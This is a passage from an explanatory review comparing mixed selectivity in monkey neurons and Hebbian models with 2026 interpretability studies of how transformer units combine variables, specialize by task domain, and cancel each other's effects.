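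Wójcik and colleagues suggest that a limit on energy use could drive the change. They trained simple networks of 400 units and found that a strong penalty on activity led to minimal selectivity, while networks without the penalty kept random mixtures. The networks received the exclusive-or as an input, so the results show how a network might drop irrelevant signals but not how it computes the relevant one. Ordinary fine-tuning does not penalize activity, so there is less reason to expect GPT-2 to lose its mixtures in the same way.

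### More mixing than random wiring produces

Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2017), in *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties*, studied monkeys that had already learned the 2013 study's memory task, which had two tests and 24 conditions. Of the 90 neurons with enough data, 77 responded to at least one variable on its own and 46 showed a significant interaction. With four possible interactions and a 5% significance level, only about 17 neurons would show one by chance.

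The researchers compared these neurons with a model in which cells received randomly weighted inputs from groups of neurons, one group for each test type, first object and second object. Each model cell added up its inputs and passed the sum through an S-shaped function. When the model had the same noise and the same share of pure selectivity as the recordings, too few of its cells had interactions. Changing the threshold or the spread of the weights brought some measures closer to the data, but never all at once.

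They then added a form of Hebbian learning to the model, in which connections strengthen between cells that are active together. They simplified this by strengthening each cell's inputs from the groups that already drove it most, then scaling all its inputs to keep their total constant. After six of these steps, the model matched the recordings much better.

An example shows why this increases mixing. Suppose a cell receives an input of 2 in the color context and 3 in the motion context, plus 2 for leftward and 3 for rightward motion. The four possible combinations sum to 4, 5, 5 and 6. With a threshold between 5 and 6, the cell fires only for rightward motion in the motion context. If the two larger inputs grow by 20% and all four are then scaled back to the original total, the sums become about 3.6, 5, 5 and 6.4. The range of thresholds that produces this selective response widens from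 1 to 1.4. Noise acts like a shifting threshold, so the cell can now tolerate more noise and still fire only for that combination.

In this example the cell had its interaction from the start, and learning only made it more reliable. Lindsay and colleagues found the same in a simplified version of their model. At some thresholds, learning made mixed selectivity more resistant to noise but didn't increase the number of cells that would have it without noise. Some of the mixing that learning appears to create may therefore have existed already and become strong enough to detect.

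### Do the two studies conflict?

The two results seem to conflict because the studies use "random" differently. Lindsay and colleagues found more mixing than random connections produce; in their model, random connections left too few cells with detectable interactions. Wójcik and colleagues found that learning moves neurons away from random mixing, where "random" describes how the coefficients are distributed over neurons. Their random model contains many interactions.

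The two teams also measured different quantities. Lindsay and colleagues counted neurons with an interaction. A population that moves from coefficients of 1, 1 and 1 to 0, 0 and 1 keeps all its interactions while its dimensionality falls. The count could even rise if the interactions became stronger at the same time.

The tasks also differed. A monkey that has to remember two objects and their order can't discard either object, so even a minimal code for that task needs many dimensions. In the exclusive-or task, a single dimension is enough to predict the reward. Wójcik and colleagues add that the monkeys in the 2013 study learned their task in parts and then switched between tests, which may have encouraged a richer code.

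The Hebbian rule strengthens whichever inputs are strong, whether or not they matter for the task, and in the model it made single variables easier to decode. In the exclusive-or experiment, however, color and shape became harder to decode. Lindsay and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch with earlier recordings, in which training made it much easier to decode whether two stimuli matched but slightly harder to decode the stimuli themselves. Their rule can explain how interactions become stronger, but not why the monkeys' neurons later lost information the task did not require.

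## How do units in newer language models combine variables and divide tasks?

Several studies from 2026 address parts of this question, although none repeats Lin's single-unit analysis. They suggest that variables mostly combine additively in a transformer's early layers and interact more in later ones, especially when the next token depends on a combination of variables. Tasks from different domains, such as arithmetic and grammar, rely on largely different MLP neurons, although this result can depend on the measure researchers use to find those neurons.

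### Adding and interacting in small transformers

The most direct measurements come from *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, which splits hidden states into a part for the task, a part for the current token and a part for the interaction between the two. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on artificial sequences. Most had 6 layers, 2 attention heads per layer and a hidden state of 128 coordinates, so they were much smaller than the smallest GPT-2.

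A hidden rule, which the paper calls the task, generates each sequence, and the model has to infer the rule from the tokens so far. In the dice experiment, the rule is a loaded six-sided die and each token is a roll. In the Markov chain experiment, the rule is a table of the probabilities of moving from each of six symbols to the next. In the regression experiment, which used a 16-layer model, the rule is a list of six weights, and the model is given six numbers and has to predict their weighted sum.

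With three tasks and six possible current tokens, there are 18 conditions. Let μ(k,a) be the average hidden state for task k and token a, and μ the average over all conditions. The task effect θ(k) is the average for task k minus μ, and the token effect ν(a) is the average for token a minus μ. The variation between conditions then has three parts:

Σ‖μ(k,a) − μ‖² = 6·Σ‖θ(k)‖² + 3·Σ‖ν(a)‖² + Σ‖μ(k,a) − μ − θ(k) − ν(a)‖²

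The last term is the interaction, and dividing it by the left side gives the interaction's share. In the regression experiment the inputs are continuous, so the researchers instead measured how much better the hidden states fit a model in which the effect of the inputs differs between tasks. The table gives the shares at the end of the sequence for the six layers that the paper lists in each experiment, from early to late:

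| Experiment | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Regression | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| Markov chain | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

The differences fit what each task requires. The next roll of a die does not depend on the current one, so predicting it requires no interaction between variables. In the regression experiment, the answer is calculated by multiplying the task's weights by the inputs, and in the Markov chain, the next symbol depends on the table and the current symbol together.

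For the Markov chain, even the size of the interaction is close to what one would expect if the hidden state contained only the prediction. The researchers drew the probabilities for each task and current symbol independently, so adding a task effect and a token effect describes them poorly. In 18 unrelated vectors arranged in three rows and six columns, the interaction accounts for 10 of 17 degrees of freedom, or about 59% of the variation on average. The expected interaction share is therefore about 59%, and the last layer's share was 51%.

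The researchers also regressed the Markov hidden states on the task, the current token and the model's output scores. The output scores accounted for essentially all of the interaction in the late layers. After task and token were included, the scores explained about 4% to 5% of the remaining variation in the first two layers and 86% in the last. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the model computes the scores from its last hidden state.

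The paper concludes that the late interaction is a signal for predicting the next token, not a genuine interaction. That distinction depends partly on which variables are counted, as it does for the unit that tracks only the choice in the motion-or-color task. The signal is pure if the prediction is one of the variables and nonlinear mixed if the variables are task and token.

These shares describe whole hidden states, but they also constrain single units. The interaction and the total variation are both sums over coordinates, so the hidden state's share is the average of the coordinates' shares, weighted by how much each coordinate varies. The interaction must therefore account for more than half of the variation in at least one coordinate of the Markov model's last layer.

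The motion-or-color task resembles the Markov chain more than the dice because the answer depends on the cue and the evidence together. If fine-tuned GPT-2 behaves like the small Markov model, the interaction between context and evidence will be largest in the last layers, including the one Lin analyzed.

### Words and grammatical classes

Interactions also occur in models trained on ordinary text. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how hidden states represent a word such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They separated an item effect shared by all uses of "walk", a class effect shared by all verbs, and an interaction specific to "walk" as a verb. They used 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and repeated the analysis with 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object.

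The sentences came from real text, and a typical word occurred only 15 to 19 times in each class. Averages over so few sentences are noisy, and noise can look like an interaction. The researchers therefore split the occurrences into two halves, estimated each component in each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates. Independent noise cancels in this product on average, while a real component remains because it appears in both halves.

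The six models had between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. All were pretrained models without fine-tuning for a task. In their last layers, the components had these shares:

| Distinction | Item | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 66–85% | 4–8% | 10–24% |
| Subject or object | 83–90% | 5–10% | 5–9% |

The interaction was below 1% at the input to the first layer, so it developed as the models processed the context. These percentages exclude differences between sentences that use the same word in the same class. Such differences made up 56% to 72% of all variation in the hidden states, while the interaction made up only 2% to 8%.

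The interaction also carried usable information. Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that distinguishes verbs from nouns in general, then trained a probe to tell the noun uses of a single word from its verb uses. The probe was 94% accurate in the largest Pythia model, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. The difference between "walk" as a noun and as a verb is therefore partly specific to that word.

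To measure how much interaction a network creates by itself, the researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer on artificial languages. In some of these languages, item and class had only separate effects. Networks with linear units can't develop an interaction from such data, but networks with rectifiers did. In 45% of runs the confidence interval for the interaction excluded zero, compared with the 5% expected by chance. However, the interaction's median share in the widest networks was only 0.56%.

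A statistically significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that the data or the task required one. The pretrained models' shares of 5% to 24% are far above 0.56%, but the comparison is rough because interactions could accumulate across a transformer's many nonlinear layers.

### Removing a nonlinearity

As explained earlier, interactions make it harder for a decoder trained in one context to work in another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure this with the cosine of the angle between a variable's effects in two contexts. In the motion-or-color task, one could compare how a switch from left to right motion changes the hidden state under the motion cue and under the color cue. If motion sign and its interaction with context occupy perpendicular directions, with variances v_m and v_i, then

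cosine = (v_m − v_i) / (v_m + v_i)

With the variances of 9 and 4 from the earlier examples, the cosine is 5/13, or about 0.38. It is 1 when there is no interaction and −1 when there is only an interaction, as in the crossing unit.

Yang and colleagues proved that rectifiers and certain S-shaped functions can't increase a positive cosine and generally reduce it. The proof assumes extremely wide networks and symmetrically arranged data. It doesn't cover GELU, the smooth function in the MLPs of GPT-2 and many later models, so the researchers tested Google's Gemma 4 E2B. In the MLP just before the hidden state they measured, they replaced GELU with a function that leaves its input unchanged.

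The test used 18 concepts, each a pair of languages such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs per concept, such as "man" and "hombre". Without GELU, the shift from one language to the other became more similar across words for all 18 concepts. Linear probes generalized at least as well as before for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

If the shift between languages differs from word to word, word and language interact. The result therefore suggests that the nonlinear function, GELU, contributed to interactions in the hidden state, as the theory predicts. The small gain in accuracy also shows that the probes mostly worked despite the interactions GELU added. Removing interactions helps someone who wants a general probe for language, but it would not help a model do the motion-or-color task, which requires interactions.

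Neuroscientists call a representation abstract if a variable has nearly the same effect in different contexts. Zeng and Wang link this kind of geometry to inference in their fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models. An abstract representation can still contain interactions. For example, if a variable's main effect has variance 9 and its interaction with context has variance 1, the cosine between its effects in two contexts is 0.8.

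### Do different tasks use different neurons?

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied how six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters divide their MLP neurons between tasks. The 46 tasks came from four domains that each rely on a different brain network in humans: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

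Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differed slightly but had different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each MLP neuron, the researchers calculated

score = change in activity between the prompts × gradient

where the gradient is how strongly a small change in the neuron shifts the model from one answer toward the other. The score estimates how much the output would change if the neuron took its activity from the other prompt. For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores.

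These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks from the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Random sets of this size would overlap by 0.1% or less, so even unrelated tasks shared many more neurons than expected by chance. Tasks of the same type, such as different syntactic problems, drew on the same neurons. This fits earlier work, cited by Han and colleagues, that found neurons specialized for grammatical number agreement.

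The researchers then tested whether the models needed these neurons. They replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with the values from the alternative prompt and measured accuracy on every other task:

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop in accuracy, same domain | Drop in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
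| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activity gave similar results. One explanation for specialized brain regions is that they save energy. Han and colleagues conclude that specialization can develop without a penalty on activity, because the training of these models includes none.

They also tested GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. Neurons apparently divide by kind of reasoning only in models that can do the tasks, so one can't assume that the model Lin fine-tuned had the same organization.

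### Specialized for a domain, mixed within a task

As in the recurrent networks, a neuron can be specialized for a domain and still have mixed selectivity within a task. Suppose the made-up nonlinear unit, whose activities are 2, 3, 5 and 10 in the decision task, has a constant activity of 2 in every arithmetic and grammar task. It is specialized because its activity varies only in the decision task, but within that task it mixes two variables nonlinearly. Conversely, a neuron's activity could depend only on motion sign in the decision task and only on whether a noun is singular or plural in a grammar task. That neuron would have pure selectivity within each task, even though both tasks use it.

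Han and colleagues' method does not distinguish between the two. If two motion-or-color prompts have the same cue but opposite motion evidence, a neuron that carries only context is equally active in both and scores zero. A high score shows that the neuron responds to motion and affects the answer, but the neuron's activity could also depend on context. Measuring the interaction would require comparing the neuron's response to motion under both cues.

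### Larger models have more selective neurons

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for MLP neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran the same text through two models and matched a neuron in one with a neuron in the other if each correlated most strongly with the other. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

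The number of matched neurons grew with the total number of neurons N as N^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so matched neurons make up a smaller share of larger models. The researchers explain this by competition between features for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features each have a neuron mostly to themselves, and those neurons are easy to match. The remaining features share neurons in combinations that differ from one model to the next.

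To measure selectivity, the researchers compared each neuron's output weights with the unembedding weights of every token. A neuron is selective by this measure if it strongly affects the scores of only a few tokens. Matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the average selectivity of the other neurons stayed near zero. The matched neurons also responded increasingly to specialized text such as code and mathematics.

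One matched neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of JavaScript found with the share of selections that were correct, was 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06.

These results suggest that large models contain both highly selective neurons and a larger population of polysemantic ones. But a neuron that affects only a few tokens can still have nonlinear mixed selectivity for a task's variables. For example, a neuron could track the correct choice and raise only the score for "right". The researchers studied pretraining and left open how later training changes these neurons.

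### When the measure changes the result

Claims about specialized units can depend on how researchers choose the units. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) checked several such claims in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, switched off the top-ranked ones and measured how much worse the model predicted each language.

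They ranked the neurons by two measures. The first multiplies a neuron's activity by the gradient of the prediction error to estimate the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. The second uses only the difference in activity between the languages. On the first measure, a neuron with an activity of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.1, while one with an activity of 1 and a gradient of 1 scores 1, so a highly active neuron can rank low if the output hardly depends on it.

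With the gradient-based ranking, removing Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, while removing English neurons clearly harmed English more than Chinese in only five. The researchers tried the activity-based ranking on nine models, and the expected effect appeared in seven for each language. The activity-based results give little support for the difference in the gradient-based results, which alone would suggest that Chinese has dedicated neurons and English mostly does not.

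Eight of the 17 models were base models, which have only been pretrained, and nine were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions. The five models with a clear English effect included three base models and two instruction-tuned ones, so instruction tuning alone does not explain the difference between the languages. The comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, however, because the base and instruction-tuned models mostly come from different model families. Instruction tuning also covers a wide range of requests, so it is a poor substitute for fine-tuning on a single decision task.

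Wu and colleagues found that results also depended on the method for neurons that respond to numbers. When they ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls as the number increases. When they used a ranking that allowed curved relationships, they also found neurons in every model that each respond most to a particular number in the middle of the range.

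Testing neurons on the data used to select them exaggerated their selectivity. In one representative model, the standardized difference between a neuron's activity for its concept and for other text was about 6 on the selection data but about 2 on new examples. Wu and colleagues forced the most selective single neurons to a fixed activity. This degraded the text without bringing up the concept, whereas adding a direction across many units did bring it up.

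Han and colleagues' gradient-based scores are a reasonable way to find neurons that affect the output, and the ablations support them. But ranking neurons by activity alone might divide the same models differently.

### Units that cancel each other out

Units that carry the same variable can also push the output in opposite directions. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, calculates a contribution t for each unit or group of units by multiplying its change in activity by its effect on the output. The measure of cancellation is

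R = (t1 + t2 + …)² / (t1² + t2² + …)

If the contributions had random signs, R would average 1. For example, contributions of 3 and 2 reinforce each other, so R is 25/13, or about 1.9. Contributions of 3 and −2 mostly cancel, so R is 1/13, or about 0.08.

Shu applied this approach to image models and to two language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, without training either language model further. The prompts gave two named entities an attribute each, such as a color, and asked about one of them. Whether the two attributes match is an exclusive-or, so a signal for it is an interaction between them.

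Shu divided the hidden state's coordinates into four blocks. In both models, each block alone was enough to rank "same" and "different" prompts correctly for all 256 new pairs of names. Each comparison used prompts with the same names, which is easier than finding one cutoff that works for all names. Even so, these models represented an interaction across many coordinates rather than in a few dedicated ones.

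The effect of this signal depended on the prompt. Shu presented the question in two ways, made the same change to Qwen's hidden states each time, and measured how it affected the scores for "red" and "blue". The average effect was +0.0065 with one presentation and −0.0018 with the other. Both effects are tiny, but their confidence intervals exclude zero, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise.

Shu also found units that worked against the overall effect of a change. Weakening their response by 10% increased the overall effect on new prompts in both language models, which confirmed that these units had been canceling part of it.

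Tests of single units in the motion-or-color task could mislead if units cancel each other's effects. Suppose that, under the color cue, rightward motion makes one unit contribute 3 toward "right" and another contribute 3 toward "left". A decoder can read the direction of motion from either unit, although motion has no net effect on the choice. Holding one unit at its average activity would make the irrelevant motion affect the answer, while holding both at their averages would leave the answer unchanged. An experimenter who ablated only single units could wrongly conclude that the intact model uses motion to answer questions about color.
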